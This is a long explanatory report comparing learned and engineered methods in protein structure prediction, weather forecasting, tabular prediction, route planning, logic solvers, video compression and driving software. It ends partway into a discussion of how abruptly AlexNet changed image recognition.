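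When CASP (2026) announced that year's contest, it still described learned methods as usually no better than classical ones on RNA and DNA. The first reported results concern proteins. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best candidate. The story does not name the engines, so it is unclear whether they include docking. The supercomputing centre itself supplied the rankings.

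## How far have learned weather models displaced physics-based ones?

Learned weather models have so far only partly displaced physics-based ones. They beat physics-based models on most standard measures, and the main European and US forecasting centres publish forecasts from them every day, but both centres also still run their physics-based models. The learned models have taken over only the half of the process that predicts future weather from an estimate of current conditions. The other half, which produces that estimate, still relies on physics-based models and also supplies most of the learned models' training data.

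### The two halves of a forecast

A forecast has to start from the present state of the atmosphere, and instruments measure only scattered parts of it. For example, a station measures the temperature two metres above the ground, a balloon measures a column of air, and a satellite records radiation at certain wavelengths (Rivera, 2026, *Predecir el tiempo directamente desde las observaciones*). *Data assimilation* combines such observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier to produce an *analysis*, a complete three-dimensional estimate of the atmosphere.

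The principle is easiest to see at a single point. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 10°C for a town, with a typical error of 1 degree, and the town's thermometer reads 12°C, with a typical error of half a degree. The best estimate weights each value by one over its squared error, so the weights are 1 and 4:

(1 × 10 + 4 × 12) / 5 = 11.6°C

Where the ocean has no thermometer, the estimate stays at the forecast's 10°C unless observations elsewhere change it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes such estimates for the whole globe using around 60 million observations (ECMWF, 2025). Its method, 4D-Var, searches for the starting state from which the physics model best matches several hours of observations, while staying close to the earlier forecast.

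The *forward model* then calculates how the atmosphere will change. ECMWF's physics-based system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the air into 137 layers of cells about 9 km wide and applies the equations of motion, heat and moisture to each cell in short steps. Suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second from a neighbouring cell that is 2 degrees colder. In one minute the air moves 600 metres, a fifteenth of the cell's width, so the cell cools by about 0.13 degrees. Many storm clouds are smaller than a cell, so programmers have written approximate rules for their average effect. The forward model is therefore an engineered method.

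Small errors in a forecast's starting state grow over the following days, so since 1992 ECMWF has also run an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 10 of 50 forecasts contain a storm, the estimated chance of a storm is 20%. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) describes the current version as 51 forecasts, run four times a day and reaching up to 15 days ahead.

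A learned weather model usually replaces only the forward model. It takes the analysis, predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours later in one calculation, and repeats the process from its own output. It needs decades of examples to learn this, and developers take them from a *reanalysis*, a history of the atmosphere made by running one version of the data assimilation over all the old observations. ECMWF's old daily analyses are less suitable because ECMWF kept changing its methods. Most learned models train on ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5.

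### From the first competitive models to daily use

ECMWF and others began exploring learned weather models in 2018, according to a timeline by ECMWF's machine-learning lead, Chantry (2026), in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System*. The first competitive ones appeared in February 2022. They included Keisler's model, which matched the US physics model, and Nvidia's FourCastNet. Huawei's Pangu-Weather followed in November.

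In December 2022, Google DeepMind presented a model that predicts hundreds of weather variables for the next ten days in under a minute. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that it beat the most accurate operational single forecast on 90% of 1,380 test targets. Chantry's timeline lists its skill only as comparable to that of the IFS on many variables. December 2022 is still a reasonable date for when learned models overtook physics-based ones on benchmarks for single forecasts. DeepMind's GenCast did the same for ensemble forecasts a year later.

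| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | First competitive learned models |
| December 2022 | GraphCast |
| October 2023 | ECMWF publishes experimental forecasts from its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) |
| December 2023 | GenCast |
| 25 February 2025 | AIFS becomes operational, producing a single forecast |
| 1 July 2025 | AIFS ensemble becomes operational |
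| December 2025 | The US weather service introduces AIGFS, its learned global model |
| 12 May 2026 | AIFS version 2 |

"Operational" means that ECMWF supports the forecasts around the clock. According to ECMWF (2025), the AIFS ensemble is over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Version 2 added ocean waves and snow cover. On the same day, ECMWF (2026) announced that it had stopped running learned models from outside developers.

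Engineers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) trained GraphCast further on the agency's own analyses, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. Protein researchers had reused AlphaFold 2 in much the same way.

Learned models are also starting to make longer forecasts. Snell (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, introduced experimental ECMWF forecasts up to six weeks ahead. A research paper with the same title, *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), reports that the model matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble in weeks two to six while using about 1/200 of the energy.

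### How much more accurate are they?

In its 2025 forecast evaluation, ECMWF found that the learned AIFS outperformed the physics-based IFS on most variables, near the ground and higher up. AIFS errors were 5 to 15% lower in the medium range, which extends to 15 days, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, Haiden and Chevallier report a gain of half a day to a day in *Forecast performance 2025*, so a five-day AIFS forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for four to four and a half days ahead. Member state representatives also noted that AIFS forecasts changed less erratically from one run to the next.

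The physics-based system was still improving when the learned one passed it, as also happened in speech recognition. An upgrade in November 2024 improved its ensemble's upper-air scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011.

AIFS uses grid cells 31 km across, compared with 9 km for the IFS. This matters most where the weather changes over short distances, as it does near the centre of a tropical cyclone. AIFS predicts a cyclone's position substantially better than the IFS but underestimates its strength. *AIFS-TC* (2026) reported an average wind speed error of 28.9 knots across 70 storms from 2025. The forecasts were on average 28.8 knots too low, which means they almost always underestimated the wind speed.

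Because the error is so consistent, a simple correction reduced the average error to 10.8 knots, statistically no different from the 10.2 knots of Google DeepMind's cyclone model, FNV3. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the corrected forecasts were also about as accurate as the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. The fact that the uncorrected model makes cyclones too weak is therefore poor evidence that intensity forecasting needs a physics-based model.

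Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's learned and physics-based ensembles on forecasts of ordinary wind speed near the ground, using 9,246 weather stations around the world from July to November 2025. The raw physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every forecast length from one to 15 days.

They then applied *post-processing*, a statistical correction that weather services use routinely. One version turns the ensemble into a bell curve, cut off at zero because wind speed cannot be negative. Two formulas set its centre μ and its variance σ²:

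μ = a + b² × (ensemble mean)

σ² = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

Past forecasts and measurements determine the four numbers a, b, c and d. The correction greatly reduced the gap between the two systems. The physics-based forecasts remained significantly better mostly over the first few days.

The coarse grid probably explains much of the original gap. A 31 km cell may average a windy ridge with a sheltered valley, and wind forecasts for a station on the ridge will then be consistently too low. Post-processing can remove this error. Terrain may also explain why ECMWF's advisers reached the opposite conclusion about wind. They judged AIFS to be ahead, especially over Europe, and found that its advantage was larger over flat ground.

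### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Average scores are of little use for judging forecasts of rare events, which are the ones people most need warnings about. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested learned models on weather outside the range of their training data. For each grid cell on land and each calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They counted anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

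Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast, at most forecast lengths. Pangu-Weather did not, but all three models predicted wind better than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

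The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the old extreme. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical equations still hold in conditions nobody has seen. They recommend keeping both kinds of model running.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler et al., October 2026) replied that this comparison was unfair because it used learned models that produce a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose a hot day is equally likely to reach 36°C or 40°C, and the old record is 39°C. Such a model would forecast 38°C, because that gives the lowest average squared error, so it would never predict a new record even though one will be set half the time.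 A single run of a physics-based model would give either 36°C or 40°C, so it would predict records about as often as they happen.

This explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but it cannot fully explain their larger errors. In the same example, on days that reach 40°C, the learned forecast is always 2 degrees too low. A physical run with no better information is right half the time and 4 degrees too low the other half, so its root-mean-square error, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, is 2.8 degrees, compared with 2 for the learned forecast. Something else must have helped HRES on record days, possibly its finer grid, the scoring of HRES against analyses from its own system, or the ability to extrapolate that Zhang and colleagues propose.

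A fairer test compares ensembles with ensembles. Developers can train a learned ensemble with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts. Lower scores are better. In the example, an ensemble with every forecast at 38°C scores 2 − 0 = 2 whichever temperature occurs. An ensemble split evenly between 36°C and 40°C scores 2 − 1 = 1. Training therefore rewards the ensemble for covering both possibilities instead of averaging them. Developers used this score to train both the AIFS ensemble and Google's WeatherNext 2. GenCast uses diffusion instead, which turns random noise into a range of plausible forecasts.

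Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble, with and without post-processing, on heat over land in 2022, using the same 1979–2017 baseline for records. The table's last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score in the final column is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

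| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records divided by forecast records | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, post-processed | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | About 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The raw physics-based ensemble gave no warning of about two in five records. When London broke its temperature record in July 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast the ensemble had made 36 and 12 hours earlier. But post-processing reduced the share of missed records to the level of WeatherNext 2, so most of the misses came from a correctable fault: the ensemble's forecasts were too cool and varied too little. The learned ensembles' better probabilities are stronger evidence in their favour than the raw ensemble's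 misses, because post-processing overcorrected the physics-based ensemble, which then predicted too many records.

The result also depends partly on which temperature data serve as the reference. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analyses, on which developers had fine-tuned both learned ensembles. With ERA5 as the reference, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble better estimated the probability of a record in three-day forecasts. When compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles were again more accurate, but by a smaller margin. They missed 50 to 52% of station records, while the raw physics-based ensemble missed 62 to 63%.

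The reply covers only heat in a single year, so it does not test the findings on record cold and wind. Neither study looked at rain. Heat is also a favourable case because temperature varies smoothly from place to place, and Kocsis and Baran's station results are a reason not to assume the same outcome for wind. ECMWF has refined its ensemble's grid since 2022, which may have narrowed the gap. Learned ensembles train on the same reanalysis as the single-forecast models, so Zhang and colleagues expect them to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather. Wessel and colleagues do not rule this out, but they found that any such trouble did not make the heat forecasts worse than the physics-based ones. The evidence now favours learned ensembles for record heat, but the best available comparison still favours physics-based models for record cold and wind.

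### What the learned models still take from physics

AIFS starts each forecast from the same analysis as the IFS. The physics-based IFS helps produce that analysis by supplying an earlier short forecast, so ECMWF could not switch it off today without losing the starting point for AIFS. The reanalysis used for training comes from the same kind of process. Where observations are sparse, a learned model therefore learns largely from the output of a physics-based one, much as Stockfish's first networks learned from its hand-written evaluation.

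The dependence became obvious when ECMWF prepared its 2026 upgrade of the IFS. The upgrade linked the analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, more closely to the ocean and sea ice, which improved the physics-based system. But when developers started the existing AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, according to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026).

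The developers had only five months of data from early versions of the new system. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of retraining the model on this data. A final round of training on the new data alone either overfitted, meaning the model learned the peculiarities of those months, or failed to learn the new analysis properly. Mixing the new data with older analyses worked better, and ECMWF used that method for version 2. Some Arctic temperature errors were still 30% larger than before when measured against the analysis, though the increase was less evident against observations.

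Progress in the physics-based system can therefore help the learned one, once developers have enough data to retrain it. ECMWF is also producing ERA6, a successor to ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years. It expects the first part, covering 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

### Forecasting from observations alone

ECMWF is testing whether a learned model can do without the analysis. Its prototype, AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), trains only on observations and starts its forecasts from them. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes a model that takes in the latest 30 hours of observations in five six-hour steps. One part of the network turns them into an internal set of numbers, another calculates how those numbers change, and a third converts them back into predicted observations.

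AI-DOP's internal numbers need not correspond to temperature, wind or anything else a meteorologist would recognise, because training adjusts them only to make the predictions more accurate. AI-DOP still has to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, but it learns how to do so instead of following a procedure people designed.

ECMWF runs two versions every day, with grid spacings of about 100 km and 30 km. They can produce a forecast within minutes of new observations arriving, and hourly updates should be possible. A model that avoids standard data assimilation could also use observations that assimilation handles badly, such as some infrared measurements affected by cloud.

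Rivera describes AI-DOP's results so far as competitive with the IFS on several measures, especially in the tropics. The test compared one year of forecasts from 2021 and 2022 with those of the IFS at that time, so it does not show that AI-DOP matches the current IFS. The prototype also predicted the structure and winds of October 2026's Storm Boelo three days ahead, though one storm is weak evidence.

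When AI-DOP ran in real time, some faulty buoys reported very low air pressure, which led it to produce small storms that did not exist. The developers fixed this by checking new observations against AI-DOP's own previous forecast and rejecting those that disagreed too much. Conventional data assimilation also relies on comparing observations with an earlier forecast, so the fix restored a small part of the process the developers were trying to remove.

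*Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that systems like this would be more vulnerable to interruptions in the observing network and changes in its instruments. It predicts that forecasters will adopt them cautiously and use them alongside other methods at first. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) goes part of the way toward such a system, using raw observations to improve the resolution and performance of a global model.

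### Combining the two approaches

ECMWF does not present AIFS as a replacement for the IFS. Its director-general, Florian Pappenberger, wrote in the spring 2026 newsletter that the objective is "not to replace physically based modelling, but to combine strengths". The IFS still supplies the fine detail and the interactions between air, ocean, land and ice that AIFS does not fully cover. Researchers are also building learned components into the IFS. For example, *Batched NN 4D-Var* (2026) presents a hybrid model framework for it.

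NOAA's results give some independent support for combining learned and physics-based models, which is useful because an organisation that has spent decades building a physics-based model has an obvious interest in keeping it. NOAA runs a learned ensemble of 31 forecasts that needs only 9% of the computing resources of its physics-based ensemble, according to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. It also pools the forecasts from both into one ensemble. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the learned ensemble's forecasts stay useful for a day longer than the physics-based ensemble's, and that the pooled ensemble consistently beats either alone.

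Pooling two forecasts can help even when one model is better, because the models tend to make different mistakes. If each forecast has a typical error of 2 degrees and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 1.4 degrees. The benefit shrinks as the errors become more alike, and models that start from the same analysis will share some errors.

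## Where do engineered methods still hold out, and which holdouts fell recently?

Weather centres now use learned models for half of the forecasting process. Engineered methods are still used for most route planning, formal logic and video compression. Prediction from ordinary tables also seemed to be a holdout until about 2025, because neural networks kept losing there long after they had won in speech and images. They now predict better on most tables, and the way they caught up helps to explain why engineered methods remain in other fields.

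### Boosted trees and the work around them

A bank's loan records might list income, postcode, job title and the date of the last missed payment. These columns measure unrelated things in different units, and their order means nothing, so the assumptions about shape and position that help a neural network with pictures don't help here. *Boosted decision trees* were the standard choice for this kind of data for about a decade. A decision tree turns the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about a row into a number. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.

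Suppose the housing company wants to predict how many days each repair will take. The program starts with the average, 10 days. One repair took 16 days, so its error is 6. The program fits a small tree to all the errors and finds that jobs needing a spare part take 5 days longer than average. It adds half of that to its prediction for every such job, including the 16-day repair, whose estimate rises to 12.5 days. It then fits another tree to the remaining errors, and repeats this for hundreds of trees.

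Boosting is itself a learned method, because training chooses both the questions and the corrections. The engineered part was the work analysts did around it. They removed faulty records, invented new columns such as the ratio of debt to income, and tuned the program's settings for each table. *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best* (2022) describes a contest to predict the energy use of buildings. Over 70% of surveyed participants rated data preparation as very or extremely important.

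*A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data* (2024) found that the largest gains on tabular data came from columns designed for a specific dataset. Neural networks needed such columns too, although they had made hand-designed features unnecessary for images. Replacing CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, with another model rarely helped much.

Boosted trees, themselves a learned method, lost their lead to a newer learned method. The newer method also took over the model fitting and tuning, and some of the column preparation, that people used to do for each table.

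### A network trained on invented tables

TabPFN, developed by the company Prior Labs, is a neural network that makes predictions for a table it has never seen, without any training on that table. Its developers train it in advance on artificial tables. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, describe how a program generates such tables for a similar model:

1. It picks the number of rows and columns, and decides whether the thing to predict is a category or a number.
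2. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects, in which each quantity depends on others through a randomly chosen function.
3. It fills in the rows by working from causes to effects. It turns some quantities into categories, hides others, and makes one the target.
4. It throws the table away if the columns contain too little information to predict the target.

In training, the network is given the targets for some of a table's rows and has to predict the rest. It trains on about 35 million tables, in 550,000 steps of 64 tables each. The tables are all synthetic, but the network learns from them how columns tend to be related. Cheng and colleagues trained it in two to three weeks on eight graphics processors, which many university groups could afford.

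An analyst then gives the trained network one table of rows with known outcomes and new rows to predict. The network's parameters stay fixed. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version whose last step in predicting a category is a weighted vote among the known rows. The network weights each known row by its relevance to the new row, and the weights add up to 1. If three past loans have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third borrowers defaulted, the predicted chance of default is 0.7.

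The first version, published in 2023, handled only 1,000 rows of clean numbers. The second, in 2025, handled 10,000, and Prior Labs says it was the first model of this kind to beat tuned boosted trees on standard tests. The version released in May 2026 can handle a million.

### How far behind are boosted trees?

TabArena is a continually updated public ranking of methods for tabular data. Nearly all of its 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053, have fewer than 100,000 rows. *TabArena* (2025) reports that neural networks already performed about as well as boosted trees or better when the ranking launched in June 2025. By September 2026, the top ten were all either pretrained table models or automated systems that tune and combine many models, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

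Prior Labs sells the model it ranks first, and two of TabArena's four maintainers are affiliated with the company. But competing companies also place boosted trees far behind. In an October 2026 snapshot by Cheng and colleagues at the Beijing company Bairong, the boosted-tree program LightGBM came 25th of 99, even after tuning. It was 370 Elo points below Google's TabFM, which gives LightGBM an expected score of about 11% against TabFM. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that the best tuned trees and networks rank more than 300 points below every size of NVIDIA's model.

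Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), who do not sell a table model, reached a similar result for credit risk in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. They tested methods on 14 sets of loans for predicting defaults and seven for predicting how much of a defaulted loan the bank would lose. TabPFN-3 had the best average on both tasks, and CatBoost was the best of the older methods. For defaults, TabPFN-3 averaged an AUC of 0.764 and CatBoost 0.750. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. For losses, TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation and CatBoost 49%.

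The researchers also shrank the larger datasets and ran both methods with default settings. TabPFN-3's lead was much greater when there were few examples.

| Task | Loans in the dataset | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults (AUC) | 750 | 0.700 | 0.677 |
| Defaults (AUC) | 30,000 | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| Losses (share of variation explained) | 130 | 0.449 | 0.325 |
| Losses (share of variation explained) | 4,600 | 0.576 | 0.550 |

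Baesens and colleagues may have put CatBoost at a disadvantage by compressing datasets with more than 99 columns into at most 99 blended ones. Blending can hurt decision trees because each split uses a single column.

TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. This matters little to a bank that only ranks applicants, but a bank that used the raw predictions to decide how much to set aside for losses would set aside too little. A standard statistical correction can fix such errors, as post-processing does for weather forecasts.

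A lead on benchmarks doesn't mean companies have switched. The licence for TabPFN-3.5's published weights forbids production use without a commercial agreement, while the main boosted-tree programs are free.

### The tables that still need their own model

*Beyond IID* (2026) tested methods on 142 datasets chosen to include harder cases. Pretrained models were clearly best on half of them, matched the best older method on another fifth, and clearly lost on 42. Many difficult properties occurred together, but after the researchers separated their effects, only two still predicted a poor result: having more than 100,000 training rows, and being tested on groups missing from the training data, such as patients at a new hospital.

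By September 2026, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on this collection. In its developer's own results, other methods still did better on large tables, on new groups, and on predicting later events from earlier ones, even though the developer, Prior Labs, let the model see some group labels that the benchmark's usual procedure removes. The winners in all three cases were ordinary neural networks tuned for each table, so fitting a model to the data at hand has outlasted boosted trees.

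Some feature engineering is still useful too. *TabPrep* (2026) identifies three kinds of pattern that current models do not capture consistently, and adding automatically generated columns for these patterns produced new best results on TabArena. However, TabPFN-3.5 no longer needs several standard column transformations, because it automatically receives each value's rank within its column as well as the value itself. Incomes and their logarithms have the same ranks, so an analyst gains little by taking logarithms first.

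People also still design the program that generates the training tables. When Cheng and colleagues improved only this program, not the network, their model gained 228 Elo points at predicting numbers, two-thirds of its total improvement. The same change added only 12 points at predicting categories.

Predicting which method will suit a tabular dataset is still hard. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of properties of TabArena's datasets. None reliably explained whether trees or neural networks did better, though 51 datasets may be too few to reveal a pattern.

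### Route planning

Engineered methods have held out much better in route planning. In the travelling salesman problem, a program looks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. LKH, a leading program, starts with a complete tour and repeatedly swaps a few of its links for shorter ones. For fleets of delivery vehicles with limited capacity, the usual standard is hybrid genetic search (HGS), the incumbent in Afifi's energy comparison.

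Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* that the usual tests understate what neural solvers can do. Researchers normally place new customers at random for every problem, so a network can't learn about particular customers. A real delivery company visits many of the same customers each week in different combinations. They therefore drew the 100 customers in each problem from a fixed pool of between 200 and 10,000, trained neural solvers on problems from the same pool, and compared them with the engineered solvers LKH and HGS. The engineered solvers' lead shrank, and in some cases a neural solver won.

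Those wins matter to companies with regular customers, but they depend on training for a particular set of places. One of the neural solvers also learned by imitating solutions from LKH and HGS.

Some reported successes are against much weaker methods. *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (Min and Gomes, 2026) describes a network, trained without solved examples, that produces a whole tour in one pass. It consistently beats the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest city not yet visited. This rule can go wrong with only four stops along a straight road. If the stops are at kilometres 0, 1, −1.5 and 4, a driver who starts at 0 and follows the rule visits 1, then −1.5, then 4, and returns after 13 km. The shortest tour is 11 km. Beating the rule shows that the network has learned to plan beyond the next stop, which the experiment was meant to test, but not that it could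 replace LKH.

A general language model can also learn to write out solutions directly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, trained one with 7 billion weights on seven planning problems, including two kinds of factory scheduling. Its answers were on average 1.0% to 8.2% worse than the reference solutions, depending on the problem, but better than those of the larger general-purpose models of the time and several simple hand-written methods. The model still depended on engineered methods, because its training answers came from specialised solvers such as LKH.

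After learning from those answers, the model sometimes broke the rules slightly, for example by overloading a vehicle. Jiang and colleagues reduced this with further training that rewarded valid solutions. *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* (Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by combining a network that scores the possible choices with an engineered routine that finds a valid solution to fit the scores. If a city can afford ten new clinics, for instance, the routine picks the ten sites with the highest scores. The network produces many sets of scores at once, and the program keeps the best solution. Every solution is valid, even if the scores are poor, but it may not be the best possible.

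LKH and HGS don't prove that their answers are the best either. Exact solvers can, including Concorde for tours and the commercial program Gurobi for a much wider range of planning problems. They divide a problem into cases and discard a case once a calculation shows that it cannot contain a better solution than the best found so far. A neural network can supply a good starting solution, but the engineered procedure still produces the proof.

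### Logical satisfiability

Proof matters even more in *satisfiability* problems, where a program called a solver looks for a way to make a long list of logical conditions all true. Chip designers use solvers to check whether any input could make a circuit fail, and they hope that none can. The standard solver picks a value for one variable and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition that rules out the combination of values responsible. Researchers call this *clause learning*, but it differs from training a neural network because the solver normally discards the new conditions after each problem.

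A neural network can guess a solution, and a simple program can check it, but no number of failed guesses proves that a solution doesn't exist. An engineered solver can produce such a proof, which a separate program can check. Neural networks are therefore used to assist the solver, for example by suggesting which variable to try next, where a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot cause a wrong answer. The suggestions have to be fast, because a solver may make thousands of these choices every second.

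### When a language model writes the rules

A language model can also improve an engineered method by writing its code. In *EoH-S*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one write short Python functions for several problems, including *online bin packing*. In this problem, the program has to put each item into a container before seeing the next, using as few containers as possible. Best Fit, a standard hand-written rule, chooses the fullest container that still has room for the item.

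The procedure tests each new function on 128 sample problems. It keeps a small set of functions that do well on different problems, prompts the language model with some of them to generate new ones, and repeats. The table gives the number of containers used beyond a theoretical minimum. The first row covers the problems Liu and colleagues used to develop the new set, and the other rows cover test problems.

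| Problems | Best Fit | One rule from an earlier language-model project | New set of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–500 items, capacity 100 | 6.3% | 12.2% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 items, capacity 500 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 items, capacity 200 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 items, capacity 500 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The new set of rules matched or beat Best Fit on every group of problems that Liu and colleagues tried. But its score counts only the rule that did best on each problem, and a warehouse that packs items as they arrive would have to choose one rule in advance. That choice can matter a lot, because the earlier single rule did better than Best Fit on the longest sequences but nearly twice as badly on the shortest ones.

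Liu and colleagues also had the language model write rules for building routes. They measured how much longer these routes were than LKH's, so LKH was still the standard to match.

It is debatable whether the engineered method has survived here. People wrote the scoring program, the search procedure and a template, but the language model wrote the rules. The sample problems determined which rules survived, much as training examples determine a network's weights. The finished rule still has the practical advantages of an engineered method. It runs without a neural network, and an engineer can read, test and correct it.

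In practice, engineered methods remain in use, but engineers have less of them to write. If these methods become easier to improve, that could also delay the switch to neural solvers.

### Video standards and driving software

In some fields, such as video compression, even a better learned method would replace the engineered one slowly. A video standard specifies exactly how a player turns a compressed file back into pictures. Manufacturers build that procedure into the chips of phones and televisions, which people keep for years. A learned format would have to save enough data to justify new chips, and video services would still have to support the old ones. Each picture also builds on earlier pictures, so if two devices round a network's calculations differently, small errors can accumulate until the video looks wrong. Learned methods are easier to adopt for compressing the video, because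 the standard doesn't specify how to choose among the permitted ways of compressing a scene. A company can use a network to choose, and existing players will still work.

In driving software, neural networks have long recognised cars and pedestrians, but the hand-written rules for what the vehicle should do are harder to replace. A company has to make a *safety case*, a structured argument that its vehicle is safe enough. An engineer can inspect a rule that stops the car at a red light, whereas the case for a learned planner relies much more on testing.

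Testing self-driving cars for rare accidents requires very long distances. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is safer. Retraining the planner weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Developers can avoid part of this problem by keeping hand-written checks on what the planner may do.

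### Why do some engineered methods last?

The need for exact guarantees explains why engineered methods remain in logic solvers and in planning problems that require a proven best answer. The routing solvers LKH and HGS, which provide no such proof, succeed for a different reason. They can calculate the length of a finished route exactly and almost instantly, so they can try a huge number of changes and keep the ones that help.

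Chess and Go programs can simulate their games perfectly, but learned methods still replaced hand-written knowledge there by improving the evaluation of unfinished games. A route planner has less need for learned judgement because it can always measure a complete route.

A shortage of data explains only some of the cases. Routing researchers can generate as many problems as they want, and Min and Gomes trained their largest network on five million. On credit data, the pretrained network had its biggest lead when real examples were scarce, because it had already trained on artificial ones. RNA structure does fit the explanation, perhaps because realistic RNA structures are harder to generate than realistic tables. Unfamiliar conditions may matter more than the amount of data. Pretrained table models have trouble with new groups, much as learned weather models do with record cold and wind.

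Tight time limits can favour either engineered or learned methods. They kept neural networks out of the best chess engines for years, and they make it difficult to play video compressed with a learned codec on a phone. On tabular data, they favour the pretrained network. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 beat AutoGluon, an automated system that combines many models, by 130 Elo points in a fifth of the time.

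Weak comparisons can make an engineered method seem closer to being replaced than it is. Beating the nearest-neighbour rule is poor evidence that a learned method can beat LKH, and Afifi's network no longer looked efficient once the genetic search was run for a shorter time. The evidence against boosted trees is stronger because TabArena's maintainers tune and combine the older methods before ranking them.

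## Were the changes abrupt or gradual?

Image recognition is the usual example of a learned method taking over suddenly. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main contest by getting only 16.4% of the pictures wrong, when every earlier entry had got at least 25% wrong. But AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, later calculated that AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of the previous trend, too little to count as a major break. The same contest results support both descriptions because a fall in error can look large or small depending on the comparison.

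### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation:

jump = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the best score on a test rises by 2 points a year, from 50 in 2000 to 60 in 2005, and a new method scores 84 in 2006. The 24-point gain would have taken 12 years at the old rate but took only one, so the jump puts the score 11 years ahead of the old trend.

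Now suppose that nobody beats 60 until 2017, when a new method scores 84. That gain equals twelve years of progress at the earlier rate, and it came after twelve years. The jump is therefore zero, though people in the field would probably still call the change sudden.

AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks an established trend. This judgment is needed because noisy or patchy data often stray from any trend line.

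### AlexNet and the two years before it

In the ImageNet contest, programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if all five were wrong. The winners of 2010 and 2011 described each picture with hand-designed features, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch, and trained only the final classifier. AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, learned its own features from the raw colour values, using 60 million weights.

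The results up to 2014 are from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the last result is from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning method | Error | Reduction from the previous winner |
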